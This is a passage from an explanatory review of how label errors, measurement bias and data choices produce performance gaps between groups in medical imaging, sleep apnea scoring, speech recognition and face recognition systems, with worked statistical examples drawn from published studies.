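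These results concern ranking, and a model can rank patients well while underestimating the risk for a whole group. The last row of the scanner table is an example. Clinicians used the right sign, density, but set the threshold too high for group B. With a little random testing, AUROC could be the same for both groups while the model missed 31% of B's ill patients and 16% of A's. Chang and colleagues could also score their models against the true illness because they had simulated it, whereas an evaluator in a hospital has only the labels.

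One study compared how often Black and white patients received nine common tests in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. It covered 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive seven of the nine tests, including blood cultures, chest X-rays and arterial blood tests. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove undertesting, because the groups may have had different illnesses.

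The share of tests that come back positive is a stronger clue, but not a conclusive one. If 20% of tested A patients and 35% of tested B patients are ill, clinicians may be waiting for clearer signs before they test B patients. The same shares can also arise when clinicians apply one standard to everyone. Suppose they test anyone whose risk exceeds 10%. If every tested A patient has a 20% risk, while half of the tested B patients have a 20% risk and half have a 50% risk, the positive shares are again 20% and 35%. Chang and colleagues recommend statistical methods that estimate the clinicians' cut-offs. They regard detecting undertesting as an open problem when the signs of illness differ between groups.

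The most direct check is to offer the test to a random sample of untested patients in each group. This costs more than analyzing old records, but it measures the number of missed cases without assumptions about how clinicians choose whom to test.

Faulty sensors can also lead to undertesting. Stanford Health Policy's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap* describes research into how oximeter errors contribute to differences in follow-up care between Black and white patients. If an oximeter shows an oxygen saturation of 94% when the true value is 91%, a clinician may not order an arterial blood test, and a later dataset may record the patient as never having had low oxygen.

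### Sleep apnea and the oxygen rule

Oximeters supply labels more directly in sleep medicine. In sleep apnea, the airway repeatedly narrows or closes during the night. Technicians count these events, and more than five per hour usually leads to a diagnosis. Under the common 4% rule, used by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, a narrowing counts if airflow drops by 30% and the oximeter shows a fall in oxygen of at least four points. A looser 3% rule accepts a fall of three points or a brief awakening visible in the brain waves.

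In a study published in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* in autumn 2026, Azarbarzin and colleagues defined breathing events by airflow and then checked what proportion met the 4% oxygen criterion, according to Healthcare in Europe. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one long-running American health study and 20% lower in another.

A constant oximeter error could not cause this. A device that reads 1.5 points high all night still measures falls in oxygen correctly, because the error cancels in the subtraction. The readings would have to change too little when oxygen changes, as they did in the pigmented skin of pigs. Suppose the falls in oxygen are exponentially distributed with a mean of four points. If the reading moves only 0.82 points for each true point, oxygen has to fall by 4.9 points before the reading falls by the four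 points needed to count an event, and 20% of the events that should count are missed.

Azarbarzin and colleagues used heart rate as a second measure because it does not depend on the oximeter. Scoring based on the heart's response showed no comparable racial difference, which suggests that Black participants' breathing was disturbed about as badly as the airflow indicated. Among Black participants in both studies, severity measured by heart rate was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while severity measured by oxygen was not significantly associated. This contrast is weaker evidence, because one association can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different. A direct comparison of the two associations would be more persuasive.

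Oxygen may also really fall less in Black participants. Saturation changes slowly when it is high, so the same pause in breathing lowers it less in someone who starts at 97% than in someone who starts at 94%. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* (Sohn, Farr and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,331 overnight studies from the University of Virginia. After adjustment for age, weight, illness and other factors, average recorded saturation was 1.56 points higher in Black than in white patients. A true difference and an oximeter error of the size Martin and colleagues measured would look the same in these records. Arterial blood samples taken during sleep could distinguish them.

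Sohn and colleagues found no racial difference in events per hour under the 4% rule (0.06 more in Black patients, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 1.1). Equal counts do not prove that the labels are right, because the oximeter could have hidden extra events in Black patients. But awakenings caused by breathing difficulty, which should depend much less on the oximeter, were no more common in Black patients either. The average was 11.4 an hour, so a hidden excess of a fifth would add about 2.3, but the interval for the difference in awakenings extends only to 0.7. These data fit poorly with a loss of events as large as 20%. A smaller loss could still be present, particularly because complete pauses in breathing count regardless of the oximeter reading.

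In *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025) compared the 3% and 4% rules in 1,354 patients at a Boston hospital. They expected that if the oximeter missed falls in oxygen on dark skin, a larger share of Black than white patients would qualify under the 3% rule alone. The shares were 10.3% of Black patients and 11.9% of white patients, a difference well within chance. After adjustment, women's odds of meeting the 4% rule were about half of men's.

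That odds ratio mixes the effect of the rule with the lower rate of sleep apnea among women under either rule. A cleaner comparison is the share of patients diagnosed under the 3% rule who lost their diagnosis under the 4% rule. The published percentages imply that about 22% of women and 15% of men did, a difference of roughly 2.5 standard errors. The figures were 17% for Black patients and 22% for white patients. These results support the contrast in the title, although the rule only partly explains why fewer women qualified for a diagnosis.

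The Boston result and the 2026 study are compatible because they measure different things. A patient with 25 events an hour who loses a fifth of them still has 20 and keeps the diagnosis. Black patients in Boston averaged 24.7 events an hour under the 3% rule, compared with 19.5 for white patients, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this greater severity may have masked the oximeter's error. Comparing the two rules also reveals little about the oximeter, because both rely on it. If a true fall of 3.5 points appears as 2.9, the event fails both rules unless the patient briefly wakes. Airflow and heart rate are better checks because skin colour does not distort them in the same way.

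### Later outcomes

When no second measure exists, an evaluator can check labels against what happened to the patients afterwards. If 4% of the B patients labelled healthy return within a year with advanced lung disease, compared with 1% of the A patients labelled healthy, clinicians probably missed more cases in B.

The comparison can hide label errors or suggest errors that don't exist. Patients with poor access to care may never return, or may go to another hospital, so a group with many missed cases can appear to have few. Correct labels can look wrong when patients fall ill only after the scan, or when treatment improves the outcomes of those whom clinicians correctly labelled ill. Deaths are harder to miss than return visits, but people die of many causes, and the mix of causes may differ between the groups.

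### Relabelling a sample

Experts can also relabel a random sample of patients. They should not see the original label or the model's answer, and where possible they should not know the patient's group. The evaluator counts wrong "ill" labels and wrong "healthy" labels separately for each group, because two groups can have the same total error rate even when their labels are wrong in opposite ways.

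The sample often needs to be larger than people expect. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and the labels miss 10 of the ill patients in A and 40 in B. Then 910 patients in A and 940 in B are labelled healthy, and only 1.1% and 4.3% of those labels are wrong. Rechecking 100 of these patients from each group would typically find one error in A and four in B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the experts would need to recheck about 400 from each group. They could recheck fewer by concentrating on patients labelled healthy whom the model scores as high-risk, then weighting the results to represent the whole group. But a model that has learned to miss the same patients as the clinicians will give those patients low scores, so part of the sample should still be random.

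An evaluator cannot always hide a patient's group from the experts, and sometimes should not. An expert can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and may need to know it to interpret the symptoms. To find out whether the group affects judgement, the evaluator can give different experts the same record with only the stated group changed. If the labels change, the experts' judgement depends on the group, but even if they stay the same, the records may be incomplete or distorted.

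Relabelling from the same records keeps their faults, such as a blurred scan or a test that nobody ordered. Human review can also leave most of a score's bias uncorrected. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of those they enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

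### Agreement between labellers

It is cheaper to have two people label each case and count how often they disagree. If each labeller is wrong at random with probability e, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the cases. A disagreement rate of 18% implies that each is wrong 10% of the time. A higher rate in one group can mean that its cases are harder to label or that the labellers took less care with them.

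Two labellers can make the same mistakes on group B, as can the clinicians who supply soft labels, so that group's labels can be badly biased even when labellers rarely disagree. Clinicians who trained on the same textbook descriptions of a disease are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Cohen's kappa, the usual summary of agreement, can also create a false difference between groups. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two labellers agree on 90% of cases in both group A and group B. In A, each labeller calls half the patients ill, so c is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. In B, each calls 10% ill, so c is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. The labels in B look much less reliable only because the disease is rarer there. Evaluators should report the raw agreement alongside kappa, separately for cases called ill and cases called healthy.

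### Automated searches

Software can search a whole dataset for suspicious labels. A common method divides the data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts, uses it to estimate the probability of each recorded label, and flags labels with low probabilities. This can work well for scattered random errors in a large group, because the model can learn the right label from similar examples that are labeled correctly.

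The method misses errors that follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern. In the last row of the scanner table, clinicians recorded every ill B patient with a reading below 65 as healthy. The model gives those labels a probability of 100%, so the search flags none of them. If the software flags labels with a probability below 10%, it flags healthy B patients with readings above 71, whose labels are correct. It also misses the errors in the row above, where clinicians overlooked a random 31% of ill patients, because the label "healthy" has a probability of at least 31% even at the highest readings. Raising the cutoff far enough would catch some of those errors but cause more false alarms.

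The search can also mistake rare cases for errors. Suppose again that the disease shows above a reading of 60 in group A and above 50 in group B, and that the search uses one model with a cut-off near 60. Ill B patients with readings between 50 and 60 will look mislabelled. If the search correctly flags 150 wrong labels in A and wrongly flags 60 of B's 400 patients, 71% of its flags are right, and a developer might delete all the flagged cases. That would remove the examples the model most needs to learn how the disease looks in B.

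Experts should therefore check a sample of the flagged cases in each group before anyone changes or deletes them. In this example, they would find that all the flags in B were wrong. Giving the search model the patient's group would reduce these false flags, but with only 400 patients from B, its estimates for that group would still be rough. Experts should also check some B patients whom the software did not flag, because a group with systematically wrong labels may have hardly any flags.

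## What did studies that tested several causes on one model find?

Each test described so far checks for one cause, but a gap can have several, or one that nobody thought to test. Parikh and colleagues tested several explanations for why models outline breast tumours in MRI scans less accurately for younger women. Researchers usually blame dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour's edges. Diagnosing the gap in chest X-ray models took several research groups, who disagreed about whether the test labels could support any conclusion.

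### Breast tumours in younger patients

Parikh and colleagues used 1,506 scans from several hospitals. Each has two outlines of the tumour, one drawn by expert radiologists and one by a program trained on other data. They treated the expert outline as correct. They divided the patients into young (up to 40), middle (40 to 55) and older (55 and over) groups and used 349 from each, the full size of the young group. They trained on four-fifths of these patients and tested on the rest, in rotation, until every patient had a score.

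The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of one outline + volume of the other)

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. If the model marks 100 units of volume, the expert marks 140, and 90 units are in both outlines, the score is (2 × 90)/(100 + 140) = 0.75.

| Training labels | Test labels | Young | Older | Gap |
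|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert, but automatic for young patients' best-outlined cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Expert, but automatic for older patients' best-outlined cases | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert, with the same mix of easy and hard cases at every age | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
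| Automatic | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The groups were equal in size, so a low share of young patients can't be the cause, but there may still have been too few of them. Young patients' tumours were on average 66% larger than older patients' and varied 70% more in size. A more varied group may need more examples to reach the same accuracy. A learning curve for each group would test this, but the researchers did not plot one.

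The model trained on expert outlines had a gap of 0.040 when measured against expert test labels and 0.056 against automatic ones. Flawed test labels therefore exaggerated the gap by 40% but did not create it. This conclusion depends on the experts outlining tumours equally well at every age. If dense tissue hides edges from radiologists too, some of the 0.040 could also come from label error. Researchers could check this by having two experts outline the same scans independently and comparing their agreement in each age group.

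Training on automatic outlines widened the gap to 0.066, because the young group's score fell by 0.051 and the older group's by only 0.024. This is good evidence that worse labels for one group can widen a gap. It does not explain the original gap, because the model that showed it never trained on the automatic outlines.

Parikh and colleagues tested whether label quality explained the original gap by swapping in automatic outlines for one age group at a time. The gap stayed stable, so they concluded that label quality did not explain it. The test was weak because they swapped labels only where both experts had rated the automatic outline "good" and its Dice score against the expert outline was at least 0.80. Swapping such similar labels could hardly have had much effect. Swapping the labels of the badly outlined cases would have been a better test.

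The gap was not clearly stable either. Replacing older patients' labels with automatic outlines raised it to 0.057, about as much as the flawed test labels did. The gap grew because older patients scored better, while the young group's score hardly changed. Automatic outlines may be more consistent than human ones and so easier to learn from, or the increase may be due to chance.

For the next experiment, they classed cases as easy or hard, mainly by how well the program had outlined them, and gave each age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases. The gap narrowed only to 0.036. They inferred that young patients' cases are intrinsically harder to learn, in ways that the number of hard cases does not capture. That is plausible, but two categories are a coarse control, since a young patient's "hard" tumour could be much harder than an older patient's. The experiments also did not test whether the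 scanner images dense breasts less clearly, which would be poor measurement.

The model trained and tested on expert labels scored 0.733 for women aged 40 to 55, almost as low as for the young group. Breast density might explain both low scores, because it usually falls around menopause. A trait found only in the youngest patients' tumours would not explain the middle group's score. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), a competition built on the same collection, reports results by age, menopausal status and breast density, though its organisers chose these categories for comparison without assuming that they affect performance. Comparing young and older women with similar density would test the density explanation.

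The Dice coefficient itself probably did not cause the lower scores for young patients. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that missing the same amount of tissue lowers the score more for a small structure. Missing 20 units gives a score of 0.89 for a 100-unit tumour and 0.99 for a 1,000-unit tumour. Young patients had larger tumours, so this property should have raised their scores.

Parikh and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for the gaps, but their standard deviations allow a rough estimate. The interval around the gap of 0.040 runs from about 0.01 to 0.07, which includes every other gap in the table. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests because the models largely share the same test patients. If a patient's scores under two models had a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the change in the gap would be about ±0.02. The rise of 0.026 from training on automatic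 labels would then exceed chance, but the rise of 0.017 from the label swap would not. With a correlation of 0.9, both rises would exceed chance. Neither calculation includes the variation between repeated training runs, which the study did not measure.

The Dice coefficient also can't show whether flawed outlines are too large or too small. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, a follow-up by the same team and a colleague, proposes a measure that can. It applies the usual automated search for suspicious labels to each pixel, subtracts the number of pixels the label seems to have missed from the number it seems to have wrongly included, and divides the result by the area that either outline covers. If a label has 80 extra pixels and 20 missing ones in an area of 1,000, the result is +0.06, which suggests that the outline is too large. Like other automated searches, this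 can miss an error that the model has learned.

The follow-up also describes a fix that makes the model draw every outline in the style of the group with the cleaner labels. When nobody knows which group that is, the method picks the one the model fits more easily early in training. The researchers acknowledge that this group may simply have easier cases. In breast MRI, for example, older patients would probably be easier to fit even if every label were equally good.

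### Did chest X-ray models underdiagnose some groups?

Public collections of chest X-rays label each image with whichever of about 14 conditions it shows, or "no finding" if it shows none. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three such collections, with 707,626 images in total. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded condition whom the model labelled "no finding".

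In the collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, had a similar pattern by sex and age, but in the NIH collection men and patients over 80 had the highest rates.

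Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this was selective underdiagnosis, because the groups with more missed illnesses had fewer false alarms. A model that was simply less accurate for those groups would have produced more of both errors.

A difference in illness rates between groups can produce the same pattern. Suppose an appearance on an X-ray is four times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones. A patient with this appearance has a 26% chance of being healthy in a group where 8% of patients are healthy, and a 50% chance in a group where 20% are. If the cut-off for "no finding" is 40%, a model that can infer the group from the image will assign "no finding" to every such patient in the healthier group, including the ill ones, and to none in the other. The healthier group will have more missed illnesses and fewer false alarms, even if every label is right.

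Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, made this objection and showed that the groups do differ in this way. Among white, Asian and Black women in CheXpert, 7% to 9% of those over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of those under 40. They identified three differences between groups that could contribute: the mix of people, how common each condition is, and how annotators label the same signs. Developers can correct for the first two by reweighting the data or adjusting cut-offs. If clinicians underdiagnosed one group, relabelling may be the only fix.

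Their second objection concerned the test set. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and clinicians recorded 20 of B's ill patients as "no finding". A model that copies the clinicians exactly would miss those 20 patients but appear perfect in both groups. A model that diagnoses everyone correctly would appear to raise false alarms for 20 of the 120 B patients recorded as "no finding", or 17%, and for none in A. The test would therefore make the unfair model look fairer. The comparison is reliable only if the test labels are right, but then the training labels would be right too, and the model could not have learned clinicians' underdiagnosis from them.

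This objection weakens the explanation more than the finding. The patients whom the models missed had a recorded condition, so the misses were real unless those records were wrong. At the chosen cut-off, a hospital would have sent more ill Black patients to the back of the queue. It remained unclear why this happened and whether a different cut-off would have fixed it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had considered separate cut-offs for each group and rejected them, partly because small groups give unreliable estimates and racial categories have unclear boundaries. They had also warned that the labels came from clinical records and might already contain the bias.

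A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022), concerned other traits that differ between the groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in a pathology magazine, they accepted several points about differences in how common illness is, training on biased data and the software that produced the labels, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use.

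*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, then tested the labels. A radiologist read 1,200 written reports from the Boston collection that the labelling software had marked "no finding", and the software was right about only 64.1% of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but with about 400 reports for each ethnic group, the check could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. The radiologist did not see the X-rays, so the check could find the software's errors but not illnesses that the original radiologist had overlooked.

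Label quality was best for patients aged 18 to 40 and worst for those over 80. The classifiers' AUROC was also worst for the oldest patients. Wrong labels might be part of the reason, although older patients' multiple illnesses could make both labelling and diagnosis harder. But in the Boston and CheXpert collections, underdiagnosis rates were highest among young patients, whose labels were probably the most accurate. Young patients' higher share of healthy X-rays is a better explanation for those rates than wrong labels.

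Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found that at a fixed cut-off their standard model missed illness more often and raised fewer false alarms in Black patients than in white patients, while AUROC and calibration did not differ significantly. As with Sutariya and Petersen's X-ray model, the likely reason is that the shared cut-off suits the two groups differently. The result does not rule out underdiagnosis in the original reports, which would affect all of these measures.

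Jones and Glocker conclude from such cases that, for any training dataset, someone can construct opposing accounts of how the data arose that fit it equally well, so measuring bias always requires assumptions from outside the data. Audits still rely on the disputed measure. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports underdiagnosis rates on the Boston collection that differ by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and the two kinds of error are again inversely related. The same objections apply to that gap.

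### Anatomy or data?

Weng and colleagues, whose cropping experiment counted against breast tissue as the cause of the gap between men and women in chest X-ray diagnosis, also tested representation. They trained classifiers for each condition on equal-sized sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. If representation were the only cause, models should always do better on the sex that supplied most of their training data, but this did not hold for most conditions. The share of women affected the results, sometimes strongly, but some models trained only on women still did worse on women.

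Weng and colleagues also looked for label errors. Patients in the NIH collection had up to 184 images each, and labelling software can misread "no change from previous" in a report as "no finding". To reduce such errors, they used one image per patient and chose one with the condition whenever the patient had any. Test scores were considerably higher than with a randomly chosen image, especially in the NIH collection, and they took this as evidence of wrong labels. But this selection could raise scores even if every label were right, because the patients without the condition were now people who had never had it in any image, and they may be easier to tell apart from ill patients.

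*Slicing Through Bias*, the follow-up by Olesen and colleagues, traced most of the pneumothorax gap to chest drains. In the NIH collection, drains appeared in 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax and 42.8% of women with one. In CheXpert, drains were equally common in men and women with a pneumothorax, but among patients without one they appeared in 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women.

A classifier that treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax would therefore find more men with pneumothorax in the NIH collection and raise more false alarms about men in CheXpert. That would explain why Weng and colleagues saw better results for men in one collection and for women in the other.

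When the researchers balanced the CheXpert test data for drains, the gap in AUROC was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so the test could have missed a small gap. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the researchers suspect that heart monitor cables have a similar effect. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the cluster with the worst results and 10% of a sample from the cluster with the best. They did not balance the test data for cables, so this remains a hypothesis.

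More images of women, corrected labels and a better scanner would not fix the drain problem if drains stayed linked to the diagnosis. Training on images taken before treatment would work better, because the model couldn't use drains to predict the diagnosis.

### When do wrong labels harm only one group?

In most of these disputes, nobody knew how many labels were wrong. An alternative is to corrupt good labels deliberately and see what happens. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, first reported the experiment in which mislabelling a random quarter of one group's ill patients did statistically significant harm only where a classifier could identify the group with a score above 0.9. Their explanation starts from an identity in probability:

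P(label "ill" | image) = Σ P(label "ill" | image, group) × P(group | image)

The sum runs over the groups, and the model learns the left-hand side. If the group can be identified from the image, P(group | image) is close to 1 for that group, so the model learns that group's labelling habits. If the image contains no information about the group, the model learns an average of all the groups' habits and applies it to everyone.

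Suppose an image implies a 60% chance of illness in both groups, but a quarter of group B's ill patients are labelled "healthy". Only 45% of B patients with this image are then labelled "ill", so a model that can identify B patients will predict that they are healthy. If the model cannot tell the groups apart and B makes up half of the data, 52.5% of patients with this image are labelled "ill", and the model still correctly predicts illness.

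Mislabelling a random quarter of B's ill patients as healthy does not change the best answer for patients with clear signs, whether or not the model can tell the groups apart. If the chance of illness is 90%, 67.5% of B's cases are still labelled "ill". When the model can tell the groups apart, the best answer changes only for B patients whose true chance of illness is between 50% and 67%. If it cannot, and the groups are equal in size, the range is 50% to 57% but applies to both groups. The total harm may be similar, but comparing the groups will not reveal it because both are affected equally. If B makes up only 4% of the data, as in the hospital example, the range shrinks to half a percentage point and the harm almost disappears.

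The evidence from the eleven pairings is weaker than the theory. All six chest X-ray pairings had separability above 0.9, and all five skin and eye pairings were below it, so any other difference between these kinds of image could also explain the results. One large difference is how common illness was. Most patients in the X-ray collections were ill, so mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients corrupted 16% to 24% of the affected group's labels. In the skin and eye collections, where few patients were ill, it corrupted only 3% to 8%, which left accuracy much less room to fall. The smallest collection also had only 420 images, so its test could have missed a considerable loss. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with different rates of mislabelling and found mostly the same order, but the difference between the collections remained.

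A later experiment avoids this problem by varying separability within one collection. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images either by scanner manufacturer, which a classifier could identify perfectly, or into random thirds, which it could not identify at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories as "not dense".

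They set the cut-off so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of the "not dense" images in a validation set, a separate sample used for tuning. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels as flawed as those in training. The table shows the share of dense breasts the model found in the mislabelled group, always judged against correct test labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | All labels correct | Wrong training labels | Wrong training and validation labels |
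|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| A random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the researchers mislabelled the Fujifilm or GE images, performance dropped almost only for that group, as the theory predicts. When they mislabelled a random third, the model did about equally well on all three thirds, whichever labels they used to set the cut-off. This comparison supports Jones and colleagues' explanation much better than the original experiment, because the images, the task and the kind of error stayed the same.

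The Hologic result shows that wrong validation labels can also do harm, by pushing the cut-off too high. With correct validation labels, the model did almost as well as before because the cut-off moved to match the shifted scores, but with wrong ones it missed nearly half of the dense breasts. Mislabelling put truly dense images into the "not dense" validation set, where they made up about a fifth of the total. If the model had flagged 90% of these images, the measured false alarm rate would have been at least 17%. To bring that rate down to 10%, the cut-off had to rise until the model flagged no more than about half of them.

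A cut-off that works well for the whole population doesn't help a small group. The false alarm rate for Fujifilm images fell from 6.9% to 1.3%, so the model had shifted the whole group towards "not dense". A separate cut-off might recover some of the loss, but the hospital would need reliable labels for that group to set it correctly. Stanley and colleagues studied scanners instead of people, tested only one rate of mislabelling, and assumed that the original labels were right.

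To measure how separable groups are, evaluators should train a new classifier on the images, because wrong labels change the features of the finished diagnostic model and can make them misleading. Jones and colleagues found that models trained on mislabelled data encoded more information about the patient's group when the images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels showed no such link. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* likewise reports that biased outlines made groups easier to separate. Biased labels could explain why a diagnostic model's features reveal the group unusually well, but so could a real difference in how common the disease is in each group.

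Label errors can harm one group even when the model's features barely separate the groups. In the breast MRI study, when the researchers clustered patients by the model's features, the most common age group in each cluster accounted for 39% of patients, compared with the 33% expected if the features were unrelated to age. Yet training on automatic outlines lowered young patients' scores twice as much as older patients'. This is likely because the outlining program's errors depended on visible traits, such as a blurred edge or an irregular tumour, that were more common in young women's scans. A model can learn those errors without any information about age.

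## How can outsiders test the causes in a model they cannot retrain?

Stanley, Jones and their colleagues trained their own models, so they could corrupt labels and observe the results. Most people who check a commercial system can only send it inputs and read its outputs. They can't draw a learning curve or inspect the training labels, but they can change one thing about the input at a time, such as the speaker, the camera or the wording of a question.

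### The same words from different speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested the speech-to-text systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers from three places in the eastern United States and 42 white speakers from two places in California. From these they took 2,141 clips per group, matched on the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip, and compared each system's output with a human transcript. They measured the word error rate:

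WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems had a large gap. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

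Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the system that caused the gap. They checked whether Black speakers used words the systems did not know. To approximate each system's vocabulary, they listed every word it produced, and these lists covered 98% to 99% of the words spoken by each group. They also checked whether grammar could explain the gap. A speech system usually contains a language model, which estimates which word is likely to come next. The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better on average, partly because those speakers used fewer different words.

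The remaining possible cause was the sound of the speech. To test it, the researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said.

| System | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
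| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on identical phrases as equally large, which is true of the ratio (about two in both tests) but not of the average difference, which fell from 16 points to 10. The phrases were short and common, so they were easier for everyone. The matched phrases show that differences in sound alone can produce a large gap, but wording may still contribute. Phrases that only one group uses cannot appear in a matched set, so the test leaves out the grammar most typical of African American English.

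The researchers thought the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. The matched phrases do not test this, and poor measurement could also explain the result. The interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, were recorded on cassette, while the others were recorded digitally. Human transcribers also marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' clips and 11% of the white speakers' clips.

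The differences between sites make recording quality unlikely to explain the whole gap. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester, compared with 15% and 18% at the Californian sites. Washington's error rate was high even though its recordings were digital. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 clips and found them most dense in Princeville and least dense in Rochester, the same order as the error rates. An evaluator could test recording quality directly by asking speakers from both groups to read the same sentences into the same microphone.

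*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) avoided the difference between regions by comparing utterances within one dialect. The study ran five publicly released models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. It examined one feature of pronunciation, the shortening of final consonants ("tes'" for "test"), and one of grammar, the omission of "is" or "are" ("she happy"). Shortened consonants mostly affected the word itself, and significantly raised the error rate of the whole utterance in only one model. Omitting the verb had a larger effect on the utterance's error rate. When the two features occurred together, their effects added up.

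Grammar therefore matters more than the averages of Koenecke and colleagues suggested, and their own examples support this. One public language model gave "he a pastor" a score of 305 and "he's a pastor" a score of 67, where a higher score means the phrase is less predictable.

Part of the grammar effect could come from the scoring. If the human transcript reads "she happy" and the system writes "she is happy", the extra word counts as an error and gives that two-word utterance an error rate of 50%. Whether this is a failure depends on what the transcript is for. A linguist or a court may need the exact words, while someone dictating a message may not mind. An evaluator should therefore count insertions separately from words that the system got wrong.

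Outsiders can also compare successive generations of systems, since newer ones tend to have more training data. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American English, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and some accents did much worse with a newer system than with an older one.

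This is weak evidence against a shortage of data. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a modest narrowing. The systems also came from different developers and differed in much more than the amount of training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech, but that total does not show how many hours came from each accent. Mojarad and Tang's comparison of models from the same family has similar limits. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the effects of the two dialect features did not consistently shrink.

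### The same faces through different cameras

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. If scores are lower for one group, the cause could be the camera or the software. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) used data from a 2018 US Department of Homeland Security test to separate the two. The researchers sent images from eleven camera systems to a single matching program, as one of them explained in a later presentation (Sirotin, 2021).

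The matching program gave two photographs of the same person a higher score if the person's skin was lighter, and measured skin lightness predicted the scores better than race did. The size of the effect depended on the camera system. Because the program never changed, the difference between cameras must have come from how they captured the images. The program could still be part of the cause, since a better one might have handled the worse images.

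Outsiders can test the causes by keeping the images fixed and changing the software. NIST (2019), the American standards institute, compared many algorithms on a database of 1.6 million police photographs. In searches of the database, some algorithms wrongly matched people from certain groups more often, but others did not, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. If one algorithm has a small gap between groups on a set of photographs, those photographs contain enough information to avoid a large one. An outsider can therefore use the best available system to put an upper limit on the irreducible error, without training anything.

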